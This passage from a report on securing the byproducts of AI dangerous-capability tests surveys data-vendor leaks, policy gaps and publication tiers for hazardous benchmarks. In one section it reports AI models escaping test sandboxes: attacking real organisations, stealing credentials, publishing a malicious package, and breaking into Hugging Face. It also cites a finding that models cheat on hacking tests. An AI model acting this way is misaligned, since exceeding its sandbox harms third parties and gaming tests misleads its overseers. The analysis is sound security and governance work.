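In practice some copies are much safer than others, so finding the least secure one can matter more than reducing the number of copies. Suppose eleven copies each have a 0.1% chance of leaking per year, and a twelfth, on a forgotten laptop, has a 5% chance. Over five years, the chance of at least one leak is about 27%. Deleting the laptop copy cuts it to about 5%, whereas deleting any one of the others hardly changes it.

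Copies often share a weakness, so their leaks are not independent, as the formula assumes. Two companies may use the same software library, or one stolen password may open both a folder and its backup. If the copies always leaked together or not at all, the five-year chance would be 1 − 0.99^5, or about 5%. Shared weaknesses therefore make the formula overstate the chance of at least one leak, as long as the 1% annual chance is right for each copy. But one failure can also expose many companies' datasets on the same day, which a calculation about a single file cannot show.

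The formula also treats *p* as constant and *n* as known. But *p* may rise over five years if attackers get better or if the staff who knew that a file was sensitive leave, and an organisation that has forgotten some copies will underestimate *n*.

Only one of the public cases below involves hazardous output from a capability test. In that case, an Anthropic model made a malicious software package in 2026. The other cases involve ordinary training material, business documents, access keys or secrets that researchers planted. They show that the channels in the table leak, but not that hazardous elicitation material has leaked through them.

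### Contractors and data vendors

Scale AI hires large numbers of people to write and label training data. In June 2025, Business Insider found that the company was running projects for Google, Meta and xAI in Google Docs that anyone with the link could open. Its reporters reviewed thousands of pages in 85 documents, some of which were marked "confidential" and some of which strangers could edit (Ticong, 2025, *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files*). Contractors called the system "incredibly janky". Scale AI said it was investigating and had disabled public sharing of documents from the systems it managed.

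The material was commercially sensitive rather than dangerous. It included labelled audio clips for Meta's chatbots and 700 prompts meant to improve the conversation of xAI's chatbot. At least seven manuals for Google listed things its chatbot Bard did badly, such as answering complex questions, and included instructions for contractors on how to fix them. A manual for a hazardous project would likewise have to show the specialists where models or novices fail, which would make it an attention hazard.

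Scale AI also left spreadsheets publicly accessible that listed contractors' private email addresses beside labels such as "high quality" and "cheating". In a hazardous project, a list like that would identify the people who know the unpublished techniques, even if their answers stayed secret.

Documents can also leave with staff. In September 2025 Scale AI sued Mercor, a rival that recruits experts such as doctors, lawyers and scientists to produce training data. According to Axios' *Scale AI sues rival "unicorn" Mercor* (2025), Scale AI alleges that a departing executive downloaded more than 100 confidential documents and shared them with Mercor, his new employer. It also claims that Mercor's lawyer conceded that the files were still on the executive's personal Google Drive. These are one side's claims, and the documents reportedly concerned business strategy, including plans for a large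 customer. But the original owner cannot see or delete copies kept on a personal drive.

A vendor may also not know who its contractors are. Five former Mercor employees told Forbes that, since November 2024, people there had suspected North Korean operatives of working for the company under stolen identities, in some cases on projects for American laboratories such as Anthropic. Forbes Hrvatska's *S 22 godine osnovali startup i postali milijarderi* adds that colleagues considered them among the best at programming tasks, and that one of the first suspects was a trusted project manager, whom Mercor dismissed after its fraud detection systems confirmed the suspicion. Mercor now uses an outside company to verify identities. The former employees' accounts do not mention hazardous work, but if they are accurate, checking the quality of the suspects' work would not have exposed them.

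The contractors may know just as little about the client. Futurism reports that Mercor does not tell its experts whose AI they are training. This secrecy protects the client's plans, but it could also leave a specialist unaware that the drafts on a home computer are part of a test of dangerous capabilities and need special care.

### The Mercor breach

Mercor suffered a security breach in the spring of 2026. Fortune (2026) reported on 2 April that the company had confirmed the breach, and linked it to an attack on LiteLLM, a free software library that many developers use to connect their applications to AI services. Mint reports that Mercor described itself as "one of the thousands of companies" affected. The independence assumption leaves out this kind of shared weakness, where thousands of organisations became vulnerable through the same piece of software.

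Nobody outside the investigation seems to know exactly what the attackers took. The extortion group Lapsus$ claimed to have the data and posted samples, which reportedly included material from Mercor's workplace chat and two videos of contractors talking to its AI systems. The Record reports that the group claimed hundreds of gigabytes, while Kannegieter's *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race* puts the claim at 4 terabytes. All of this is unverified, as are reports that the breach exposed customers' datasets and information about their secret projects.

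The alleged asking price was $1 million for a non-exclusive copy. Kannegieter points out that Mercor pays its contractors more than $1.5 million a day to produce such data, so a buyer would get the data for less than one day's wages. A seller who doesn't offer exclusivity can also sell to several buyers, and deleting the first stolen copy then achieves little.

Customers reacted before anyone had established what was missing. Meta paused all its work with Mercor indefinitely, and other major laboratories were reconsidering theirs, according to a Wired report relayed by Mint. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026) reports that Meta had still not resumed work by late July. It also lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind among Mercor's main customers and attributes about 91% of Mercor's revenue in the first half of 2026 to companies that build foundation models.

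None of these reports says that the stolen data included material for tests of dangerous capabilities. Mercor's experts include biotechnology researchers, but most work in that field is harmless. A developer that had placed hazardous work with such a vendor would have difficulty finding out whether it had been stolen. The 20 MB of demonstrations in the example would be one part in 200,000 of a 4-terabyte theft. The thieves could have the file without noticing it, and the vendor could take weeks to work out whether it was in the stolen data.

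### Vendors with many customers

A vendor can spread similar material to several laboratories without any breach, by selling to all of them. In the weeks after the Mercor attack, contractors and applicants filed at least seven class actions against the company. Most complaints concern personal data, but according to Kommersant's *ИИ-компанию Mercor обвинили в раскрытии персональных данных работников партнерам*, which cites The Wall Street Journal, some plaintiffs also accuse Mercor of training clients' models on material that may belong to other companies. Mercor called the claims speculative and promised to refute them in court.

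In December 2026, the founders of Scale AI and Micro1 publicly criticised Mercor for selling training data to Chinese clients. Куликова, citing Forbes in *Миллиардеры ИИ-рынка поссорились из-за Mercor*, reports that Mercor's chief executive confirmed the company has Chinese clients but said they bring in less than 1% of its revenue. He denied helping anyone copy OpenAI's or Anthropic's models. Scale AI and Micro1 compete with Mercor, so the critics have an interest in making it look untrustworthy.

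If Mercor's figure of 1% is right, its sales to China were about $6 million of its $614 million revenue in the first half of 2026. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* cites a Forbes estimate that the six largest Chinese laboratories together spend about $500 million a year with American data companies. Some of that money pays for reinforcement learning environments, but nobody has estimated how much. The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* reported in November that the company plans to open an office in Asia next year and is seeking Chinese model developers as customers.

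These reports do not establish that Mercor passed on another client's file, which is different from selling data to a Chinese laboratory. But the same knowledge can also reach two customers through the people who produced the data. A specialist who has spent a month writing down how to overcome a difficulty can do it again for another customer, faster and from memory. The vendor's reviewers will also have learned which kinds of answer improve a model. A contract can forbid a vendor from reusing the file, but it is hard to stop people from using what they learned by making it.

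### Storage inside companies

Once the dataset reaches the developer, its safety depends on the developer's staff and systems. An xAI employee accidentally published an API key on GitHub, a code-sharing website. KrebsOnSecurity's *xAI Dev Leaks API Key for Private SpaceX, Tesla LLMs* (2025) reports that the key gave access to at least 60 private or specially trained models, some of which appeared to have been trained on SpaceX and Tesla data. GitGuardian, a company that searches for exposed keys, warned the employee on 2 March 2025. The key still worked on 30 April, when GitGuardian contacted xAI's security team. Someone removed the code from GitHub within hours.

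The key allowed people to query models but not to download datasets, and KrebsOnSecurity reports no misuse. The delay is more useful here. One person received an automatic warning about a serious mistake, and nothing happened for almost two months. In the formula, a copy's risk of leaking would therefore stay high until someone acted on a warning, instead of being a separate 1% chance each year.

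Smaller organisations may have weaker defences. The Hacker News' *We Scanned 1 Million Exposed AI Services* (2026) describes a survey by the security company Intruder of AI software that organisations host themselves and have left reachable from the internet. A significant number had no login, because many of these programs don't require one by default. Some exposed users' complete conversation histories. More than 90 installations, in sectors including government and finance, let anyone read or change chatbots' prompts and workflows.

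Intruder sells security services and has a reason to stress its findings. It also did not report that any of these systems belonged to people testing for dangerous capabilities. But conversation histories are much the same as transcripts, and a chatbot's prompts and workflows are the main parts of a simple scaffold. An evaluation team that installed the same software with its default settings would be exposed in the same way.

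### Prompts sent to other companies' models

Testers can easily overlook the copy held by a hosting company, because they only send requests and never hand over a file. HD Moore, the chief research officer of the security firm Dragos, tried to find out where such requests end up. Cybernews' *AI routers are leaking your passwords. Here's the proof* reports that he and his colleagues sent nearly two million prompts to AI services between July and November 2026. The prompts contained invented passwords, keys and web addresses that no real system used.

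UA.News' *Study finds secret leaks in AI service chains* reports that researchers put each secret, such as a password or an address, in only one request to one provider. If anyone later tried the password or opened the address, the researchers knew which request it had come from. To find out where the secrets leaked, they sent identical requests to the same model through different resellers and compared the results.

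Attackers appear to have broken into at least three hosting providers. In the worst case, they obtained a couple of hundred keys, tried some within hours and used them tens of thousands of times. The provider had rejected some of the stolen requests before any model ran, so Moore infers that the intruders were copying data as it entered the system. They might therefore steal a tester's prompt even if the request failed.

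Prompts were also exposed without a break-in. Some services send each request to whichever company offers a suitable model at a good price, and several of these resellers could read and keep customers' prompts with ordinary logging tools. According to UA.News, one Chinese AI laboratory's systems opened secret addresses included in more than half of the requests sent to its models between July and October. The same happened with requests sent through some American hosting companies that resold the laboratory's models.

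Asking for privacy made no obvious difference. Many services offer "zero data retention", a setting under which the provider is supposed not to store requests or answers. The Chinese laboratory's systems opened the addresses from about two-thirds of the requests marked with this or a similar setting. This figure alone does not prove that anyone stored the text, because a system might open a link immediately to help answer a request. Later visits are harder to explain this way. Techno-Science reports that someone in China opened one address 24 days after the researchers had sent it, and that several more devices opened it afterwards. Another secret address appeared in a Chinese company's internal chat.

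The secrets were fake, so the study provides no direct evidence about hazardous datasets, and Techno-Science notes that it does not show that every provider discloses its customers' conversations. But it is relevant to two stages of an elicitation project. Testers who have another company's model write synthetic examples usually put real demonstrations in the prompt, and testers who compare several models on the same graded tasks send every question to every provider. Moore advises running models on one's own computers or, failing that, dealing directly with a major provider. A large developer can use its own models for most of this work, so the risk is probably greater for small evaluators looking for cheap access.

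### One testing firm, several laboratories

Material from different developers can also come together at outside evaluators. In August 2026, Ofonagoro reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta AI Breaches Shared the Same Testing Vendor* that recent security incidents at the three companies had one testing firm in common, Irregular. The report raises concerns about containment and reliance on third parties, but it is not evidence that Irregular leaked a dataset.

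When several laboratories use the same evaluation firm, the firm can learn from each project, and the laboratories need not all build the same difficult tests. But sharing an evaluator also makes their risks less independent. If three laboratories give hazardous tasks to the same firm, one intruder or badly configured server there could expose all three collections. A mistake in the firm's test environment could also affect every laboratory that uses it.

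### A test output that escaped

In the cases so far, people or companies held the material that got out. Anthropic's case, disclosed on 30 July 2026, began when a model made something harmful during a test and released it.

Anthropic had used its Claude models in 141,006 cybersecurity evaluations that were supposed to have no connection to the internet, but an error left some of them connected. Gallagher, Manson and Robertson report that in a handful of cases a model attacked real organisations, which it treated as part of the exercise. In one case, the model took credentials and a database. In another, it stole credentials using malicious software it had distributed.

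Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026) adds that the software was a package made by Claude Mythos 5 and that it ran on 15 systems. The model had placed it on PyPI, the public registry from which programmers worldwide download Python packages, so it reached computers whose owners had nothing to do with the test.

The model itself moved the output from the test to the outside world, rather than an engineer making a backup or a vendor checking quality, so rules about which staff may share files would not have stopped it. The isolated environment should have stopped it, and security companies routinely depend on the same barrier when they handle dangerous software. Gallagher and colleagues quote Ciaran Martin, a former head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, who said that many people in the field would see the lapse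 as "sloppy".

The number of evaluations also matters, because a failure too rare to appear in a small trial can be almost certain in a large testing programme. If the chance of an escape had been only 1 in 47,000 each time, 141,006 independent evaluations would have had about a 95% chance of producing at least one. This is not an estimate of the true rate, because real evaluations share software and settings and so are not fully independent. Models may also look for ways around a test's limits. Gallagher and colleagues cite a study by the AI company Dreadnode that found that leading models routinely cheat on hacking tests and that telling them not to does not reliably stop them.

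For up to three months, nobody at Anthropic knew that anything from its tests had got out. The earliest breach dated from April, but the company found the breaches only in late July, when it searched its test records. It did so after OpenAI disclosed that its own agents had broken out of a test and into Hugging Face, a site that hosts open AI models. Removing a package from a registry prevents new downloads, but computers that already have a copy keep it until their owners find and delete it.

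## Which company policies, standards and laws cover byproducts?

Most rules on AI security protect model weights. OpenAI also counts training data among its critical assets, and older laws on exports and weapons can apply to almost any file. But specific duties to look after the demonstrations, tasks and records left over from a capability test are hard to find. Some rules that protect weights also lead developers to produce more of this material or keep it longer.

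### How weights became the asset to protect

In July 2023, seven American AI companies promised the White House that they would invest in security for "proprietary and unreleased model weights". *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a RAND report by Sella Nevo and other researchers, lists 38 kinds of attack and sets out five security levels, SL1 to SL5, that companies can use to describe their security. Each level should stop stronger attacks than the one before, from amateur attempts at SL1 to top-priority operations by the most capable states at SL5.

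AI policies now cite these levels. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, recommends security roughly equivalent to SL4 for models that could replace the rare experts needed to develop new biological or chemical weapons. METR (2025) wrote an example framework for an imaginary developer, based mainly on the EU's code of practice for AI models. The framework sets SL3 as the minimum and lists protections for unreleased weights, such as encryption.

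Google DeepMind (2025) reasonably concentrated on weights because anyone who obtains them can remove most of a model's safeguards. That reason doesn't apply to datasets, which have no safeguards to remove. RAND's levels would still apply because they describe the attacker rather than the target. A developer could keep its expert demonstrations at SL3, though it would need to change some measures, such as limits on how fast data can leave a network. RAND has since extended its framework to other secrets, but Anthropic still cites SL4 only for access to models and their weights.

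### The companies' own frameworks

Anthropic does not name datasets, scaffolds or transcripts among the things to protect in the current version of its policy, which took effect in July 2026. For models that could help people with basic technical training make known biological or chemical weapons, it recommends guarding against catastrophic harm through a developer's products or "via theft of model weights". For more capable models, it widens the second concern to "unauthorized access to or modification of models", which still does not cover theft of a training set.

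In May 2025, Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that its ASL-3 security standard has to stop. One reason it gave was that relatively few employees could steal a model, so they did not change the level of risk much. That may be right for model weights, but far more people could copy a small text file, including vendors' staff who have no access to the model.

Anthropic does have rules for one document that comes out of testing, the Risk Report, which it publishes every three to six months. The report covers Anthropic's evaluations and their results, and the company may remove details that someone could use to cause harm. Until July 2026, all staff with ordinary clearance were to receive the unredacted version. Anthropic now promises it to at least 200 employees, because some of the contents may be too sensitive for wider circulation. Outside reviewers get a fuller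 version than the public does, and Anthropic says it would not withhold information from them merely to reduce the risk of a leak. This is reasonable, since reviewers can't judge material they haven't seen, but their copies then need protection too.

OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* uses broader language, limiting access to "systems and data" according to each person's job and need to know. Read literally, this covers every byproduct on OpenAI's computers. The framework also calls for continuous vetting of outside suppliers, though as part of securing hardware and software. OpenAI does not single out material from capability tests, and it introduces these controls as a response to the risks of deploying highly capable models. It is unclear whether the controls still apply to a test's training data after OpenAI has retired the model.

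The framework's wording may change, since Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI was rewriting it in August, after the Hugging Face breach. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described keeping models in sandboxes (isolated computing environments) during research and monitoring them closely once staff use them. Better sandboxes would help stop a model from releasing a finished output, as Anthropic's model did with its malicious package, but would not affect a copy in a vendor's backup.

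The clearest mention of data is in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet its legal obligations in California and the EU. It aims to protect "critical assets, including model weights, training data, and customer data". Demonstrations and synthetic examples count as training data if OpenAI has trained a model on them. It is less clear whether the 52 unpublished laboratory protocols in TroubleshootingBench are covered, because OpenAI uses them for testing. Transcripts are also hard to classify. Successful ones become training data when a developer trains a model on them, but they are just as sensitive beforehand.

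OpenAI's list of specific controls is also narrower than its list of assets. OpenAI promises encryption, approval by several people and detailed logging for unreleased weights. It also promises to limit access to model parameters, but it promises nothing comparable for training data. Other measures on the list, such as screening staff and contractors, protect data indirectly. OpenAI calls the list non-exhaustive, so it may well have controls that it has not described.

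Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) says its security measures are intended to prevent "the exfiltration or unauthorized modification of model weights", where exfiltration means copying something out without permission. When the company decides whether a dangerous model's risk is acceptable, it also considers whether the weights have the recommended level of security. Measures such as managing who can log in to which systems could also protect datasets, but that is not their stated purpose. The commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes this version's new, stricter security level but criticises the framework for relying on the company's own judgement with little outside accountability. Outsiders would therefore struggle to check how well Google protects anything beyond the weights.

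All three companies also commit to work that creates byproducts. OpenAI tests models with the best scaffolds available, uses versions that rarely refuse, and may fine-tune a model if it plans to release the weights. Google DeepMind also adds scaffolds and extra computation to its tests. Anthropic plans to identify the most worrying routes to new biological weapons and share them with policymakers. This would help governments prepare, but the resulting document would be an obvious attention hazard.

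Safety measures can make records last longer, too. Anthropic plans to collect logs of all its critical AI development work in one place and have AI search them for security threats. One of OpenAI's example safeguards against a misbehaving model is to log every action it takes in a database that nobody can edit. Such logs would have helped Anthropic find its escaped package sooner. If the logs cover dangerous-capability tests, though, they would also accumulate transcripts, and in OpenAI's example nobody could remove the hazardous ones.

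### AI laws and official guidance

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It requires large AI developers to describe publicly how they secure "unreleased model weights" from unauthorised modification or transfer, and to report critical safety incidents to the state. These incidents include theft of weights that leads to death or injury, but the law has no equivalent category for theft of a dataset.

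The law also defines catastrophic risk in terms of a model. It covers the risk that developing, storing, using or deploying a developer's frontier model (one trained with an exceptionally large amount of computation) could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. If a thief stole expert demonstrations from a company and trained an open model on them, the company's own frontier model would have played no part in any resulting harm. A court might accept that writing the demonstrations was part of developing the company's model, but the law does not make this clear.

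Under SB 53, a model's output does not create a catastrophic risk if people can get substantially the same information from a source other than an AI model. A transcript that repeats a textbook would therefore not count, which fits the idea of marginal risk. New York's amended RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, closely follows the California law and also focuses on models and their weights.

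The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to provide adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. Companies can show that they comply by following the safety and security chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. The chapter's security commitment concerns unauthorised release, unauthorised access and model theft, and its detailed controls mostly cover model weights (which the Code calls "unreleased model parameters"). The control headings in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* closely match the Code's, which may explain why OpenAI names training data as an asset but lists no separate controls for it.

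The Code exempts a model from the security commitment if people can already download a more capable one. This exemption makes sense for weights but less sense for byproducts, because a file of unpublished techniques is no less sensitive when a better model is available.

Under the Code, developers also send the EU's AI Office reports that include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. They keep documentation about the model for at least ten years. Regulators need some raw records to check a developer's conclusions, but a few samples from a biological or hacking test could be among the most sensitive parts of the report.

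The US standards agency NIST has written voluntary guidance, AI 800-1, on preventing the misuse of powerful models. The second draft, from January 2025, devotes one of its seven objectives to the risk of model theft. Like the EU's drafters, NIST describes the danger as the loss of a model.

### Export controls

Older laws can apply to a file because of its contents, even if AI rules don't cover it. The US Export Administration Regulations cover "technology", meaning the information needed to develop, produce or use an item on the government's control list. The information can take almost any form, including manuals, tables, drawings and spoken advice. The list includes dangerous pathogens, toxins and some laboratory equipment. An expert demonstration of how to produce one of these items might therefore need an export licence before anyone sends it to another country, whether a specialist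 or a model wrote it.

If a company shows controlled information inside the United States to a foreign national who is not a permanent resident, the regulations also treat this as an export to that person's country. AI companies employ many foreign researchers, so a developer may need licences for its own team. Data vendors recruit specialists around the world, and a vendor that doesn't know who its contractors really are can't tell whether it needs a licence.

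The regulations also control technology for developing "intrusion software", a category that includes many exploits, and software specially designed to create or deliver it. These controls might cover a scaffold built specifically to produce working exploits, but they would not cover one that only gives a model a command line. The rules make exceptions for reporting flaws and responding to attacks, so that defenders can share what they need to fix a problem.

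Export controls generally don't cover published information, so nobody needs a licence to send abroad a benchmark that anyone can download without restriction. The controls can still influence what becomes public. Sensitive material was removed from the WMDP benchmark before publication, and care was taken to comply with export law. But the controls give no protection once a hazardous file is openly available, which is when the most people can use it.

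In January 2025 the US Commerce Department also announced export controls on the weights of the most advanced closed AI models. In May 2025 it said it would withdraw the rule and not enforce it. The rule would not have added any controls on datasets.

### Weapons law and contracts

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans countries from developing chemical weapons and from helping anyone else do so "in any way". US law makes the same conduct a crime for individuals. Research to protect people against such weapons is legal, so testers who study the risk for a proper purpose do not break the ban simply by writing down their findings.

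A separate US law makes it a crime to distribute instructions for making a weapon of mass destruction, either intending them to be used in a violent federal crime or to someone the distributor knows is planning one. The law has no general exception for public information, because the offence depends on what the distributor intends or knows. A company that loses a dangerous file through carelessness would therefore be unlikely to break it.

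Contracts can cover any byproduct, including ones regulators haven't considered. Nondisclosure agreements, such as METR's for the gpt-oss review, commonly exclude information that is already public, and they bind only the people who sign them. Trade secret law goes further by letting the owner sue anyone who steals secrets or knowingly receives stolen ones. It applies only if the owner took reasonable steps to keep the information secret and the information is valuable because others don't know it.

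In both cases, the owner decides what to protect and whether to go to court. A company may have little commercial reason to sue over a leaked hazardous file that its competitors don't want. It can also agree to let a vendor keep or resell such a file, because contract law protects the company's interests, not those of the people the file might endanger.

### Grading biological data by hazard

A 2026 proposal would regulate some data because of what AI models can learn from it. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026) made the case for it in *Science*, and *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* sets out five Biosecurity Data Levels, numbered 0 to 4. The proposal assigns types of pathogen data to levels according to how much training on them would be expected to add to a model's dangerous capabilities, such as predicting which variants of a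 pathogen would spread more easily. Technical restrictions increase with the risk, as they do across laboratory safety levels, and there are separate arrangements for data that scientists have yet to create.

Most biological data would remain open. The Cognitive Revolution's *Bioinfohazards*, an interview with co-author Jassi Pannu, puts the restricted share at about 1%. According to Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026), the argument for acting early is that nobody can recall high-risk data once it is on the open web.

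Some evidence suggests that withholding data works. The Cognitive Revolution reports that the developers of Evo and ESM, two families of models trained on biological data, left out datasets such as the DNA of viruses that infect humans. The models became much worse at dangerous tasks but kept their useful abilities. But filtering had little effect on gpt-oss, perhaps because general text describes the same biology in many places. Rozenshtein, Pannu and Bloomfield (2026), in *Scaling Laws*, also discuss the difference between general-purpose models and those made for biology.

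Axios reports that more than 100 researchers endorsed the framework. Bloomfield and colleagues say more cautiously that the researchers supported an appeal that followed a conference marking 50 years since Asilomar, the 1975 meeting on the safety of genetic engineering. The signatures therefore show broad concern about the misuse of biological AI, but not necessarily agreement on the boundaries between the framework's levels.

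A University of Virginia writer calls *Science*'s proposal "great", but *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) asks how it would have worked in the first weeks of the pandemic, when its levels might have restricted much of what researchers needed to share. Scientists most need data about a dangerous virus during a new outbreak, which is also when that data is most likely to look hazardous. Fast emergency access could reduce this conflict, but someone would have to set it up and approve its users before the outbreak. Axios notes that the Trump administration is moving in another direction, with a plan to train AI on enormous scientific datasets.

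NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) would put the controls on tools instead. Providers would sort biological AI tools by risk, decide who has a legitimate need for them and verify users' identities. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026) treats the two proposals as complementary. NTI's approach could cover a scaffold that gives a language model access to a risky biological tool, because the provider would still control the tool.

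The data levels would probably miss most material from AI capability tests, because they apply to particular types of pathogen data and most expert demonstrations consist of written know-how. Some graded tasks could fall within them. OpenAI has tested models on how small changes affect a human protein, and a similar test using a dangerous pathogen would need an answer key containing the sort of data the proposal aims to restrict. Regulators could also apply the proposal's underlying criterion, how much a file would add to a model's dangerous capabilities, to demonstrations and transcripts. They would then have to judge written know-how case by case, which is harder than recognising a type of laboratory measurement.

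The table compares what each policy, law or proposal covers. "Silent" means that the text does not mention the item among the things to secure, although general security measures may still protect it. "Data" includes both expert demonstrations and synthetic examples.

| Policy, law or proposal | Weights | Data | Graded tasks | Scaffolds | Transcripts | Finished outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
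| Anthropic, *Responsible Scaling Policy* | Named | Silent | Silent | Silent | Silent | Silent |
| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework* | Covered | Only as "data" | Only as "data" | Only as "systems" | Only as "data" | Only as "data" |
| OpenAI, *Frontier Governance Framework* | Named | Named, as training data | If used for training | Silent | If used for training | Silent, apart from sandboxing |
| Google DeepMind, *Frontier Safety Framework* | Named | Not in the stated aim | Not in the stated aim | Not in the stated aim | Not in the stated aim | Not in the stated aim |
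| EU Code of Practice | Named | Silent | Silent | Silent | Silent | Silent |
| California's SB 53 | Named | Silent | Silent | Silent | Silent | Silent |
| New York's RAISE Act | Named | Silent | Silent | Silent | Silent | Silent |
| NIST AI 800-1, second draft | Covered, as model theft | Silent | Silent | Silent | Silent | Silent |
| US export controls | 2025 rule not enforced | If controlled and unpublished | If controlled and unpublished | Some hacking tools | If controlled and unpublished | If controlled and unpublished |
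| US law on weapons information | Unclear | With criminal intent or knowledge | With criminal intent or knowledge | Unclear | With criminal intent or knowledge | With criminal intent or knowledge |
| Contracts and trade secret law | If secret | If secret | If secret | If secret | If secret | If secret |
| Biosecurity Data Levels (proposal) | Silent | Only listed pathogen data | Only listed pathogen data | Silent | Only listed pathogen data | Only listed pathogen data |

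## What should be published, kept or destroyed?

Few rules cover the leftovers of a capability test, so the people who ran it mostly decide whether to publish each item, keep it under guard or destroy it. Nobody can recall a published file, and a destroyed one may be impossible to replace. Keeping everything under guard leaves both other options open, but every extra copy and every extra year adds to the chance of a leak, as the earlier leak calculation showed.

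### Three tiers for reporting a test

Developers have to report enough about a test for outsiders to trust it, without giving attackers the hazardous parts. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025) sorts the information from a biological test into three tiers. An item moves to a wider audience only if the developer is highly confident that sharing it there won't create an information or attention hazard. The last column of the table applies the tiers to the museum's Linotype test, assuming for illustration that repairing a Linotype is dangerous.

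| Tier | Who may see it | What belongs there | Linotype example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Everyone | The research question, general methods, main results, limitations and a harmless sample task | The model repaired 56% of simulated faults |
| 2 | Trusted networks, such as government agencies, other developers and key vendors | Full threat models, detailed methods and ways of enhancing the model | How the museum's scaffold searches the manuals |
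| 3 | Those responsible for safeguards, such as the developer and sometimes a government agency | Specific weaknesses of a model, training data and private datasets | The mechanics' sixty worked diagnoses |

The right tier often depends on the test result. A developer would normally name the model it tested, but not if the test exposed a weakness that could make biological attacks much easier. The Forum suggests that information about such a weakness could move out of Tier 3 once the developer has fixed it, or after a set period such as 12 months.

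The Forum makes no such exception for training data. It wants developers to keep private the specific data they used to raise a model's score on a biology test, although they may say they left out a subject such as virology. Under a strict reading, OpenAI could not have named the public benchmarks in its gpt-oss training mixture five months later, though naming them probably did little harm.

The Forum doesn't list transcripts or finished outputs, and it doesn't discuss where to store an item or when to delete it. By its logic, a transcript that shows how to get dangerous answers from a particular model would belong in Tier 3.

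### How WMDP's makers screened it

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) published 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and hacking that had cost more than $200,000 to develop. AI developers had kept their own tests private, so outside researchers had lacked a common way to measure hazardous knowledge in models or to study how to remove it.

As a first precaution, the team wrote questions about things close to the most dangerous knowledge, such as earlier steps, neighbouring topics and single components, instead of asking about it directly. Specialists then flagged any question they thought was sensitive, and the team dropped it immediately. Two more specialists checked each biology and chemistry question, because most of the concerns were about those subjects. Outside lawyers helped the team check the release against US export controls.

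Li and colleagues removed 122 sensitive biology questions and kept them as a private test. Two open models scored about as well on these as on the public biology questions, before and after being trained to forget hazardous knowledge. This is a good argument for publishing screened questions, because it suggests testers can measure dangerous knowledge without printing it. But if scores on the two sets rise together as well as fall together, training on the public questions could make a model better at the withheld ones, a possibility the researchers didn't test.

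Li and colleagues also collected the scientific papers behind the biology questions for experiments in unlearning, which means training a model to forget a subject. The papers were already in a public database, but the collection saves readers the search. The request form for this collection is *Access to CAIS & SecureBio WMDP-Bio Unlearning Forget Corpora*, by SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit that co-led the project. Applicants name their institutions and everyone who may have access, and agree not to share the files without permission.

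Jassi Pannu, a co-author of the proposal for Biosecurity Data Levels, favours a similar approach to risky biological data. She told Axios that legitimate researchers should have access, but that nobody should post the data where "no one can track who downloads it". A form provides a list of names to check after a leak, but it can't stop an approved user from sharing the files.

The WMDP questions were released without such a list. The makers later removed some biology questions because they had too little potential for misuse, and some hacking questions because they were too long. They asked users to download the set again, according to a copy of the project's notes on Ecosyste.ms. The download on CAIS's *WMDP Benchmark* page now has about 3,670 questions, but the makers cannot delete the old version from other people's computers. That doesn't matter here, because the removed questions were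 harmless. If a specialist had noticed a dangerous question a week after the release, the makers could still only have removed it and asked users to download the set again.

### A test with fewer public answers

The Virology Capabilities Test, or VCT, measures how well a model troubleshoots laboratory experiments with viruses. SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* explains how the organisation built it. Sixty-eight virologists contributed more than 500 questions from their own laboratory work, and other experts reviewed and edited them without knowing who had written them. SecureBio discarded any question that a non-expert could answer by searching the web, and 322 remained.

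The VCT is riskier to publish than WMDP, even though both consist of questions. Many of WMDP's biology questions came from papers that anyone can read, while SecureBio chose VCT questions whose answers are hard to find.

SecureBio limited the danger partly by leaving out a small part of virology that it judged excessively hazardous. It says that researchers use all the techniques in the test every day for beneficial work. Its announcement doesn't specify who may obtain the questions. Some developers have access, since the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a model's results on the 107 text-only questions in what is now a 279-question set. SecureBio is more explicit about some of its newer biology tests, which its *2025 in Review* describes as non-public.

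Keeping questions private makes errors in them harder to find. SecureBio noticed a few cases where AI models consistently disagreed with the experts' answer key. Either the models or the key could be wrong. Outside virologists could help determine which if they saw the questions, but publishing the questions would also make them available for training.

### Where openness and secrecy collide

Secrecy can also hide a bad test. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) cites the drug company Merck, which obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years. The paper also finds that AI developers often omit basic details of their tests. It proposes a reporting standard, written after consulting 23 experts, with 28 criteria for what a report should state, including how many questions a test has, who wrote the answer key and which scores would show that a model lacks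 a dangerous ability. A report earns a full point, half a point or nothing for each criterion.

In one criterion, McCaslin and colleagues ask developers for a sample question and answer from every test. This is difficult when the test is about weapons, so they allow developers to black out the dangerous parts. Their invented example omits the pathogen's name and roughly 600 words of laboratory steps. A reader can still see what kind of task it is, how long an answer it takes, and that its difficulty is about average for the test, but can't tell whether the hidden answer is correct.

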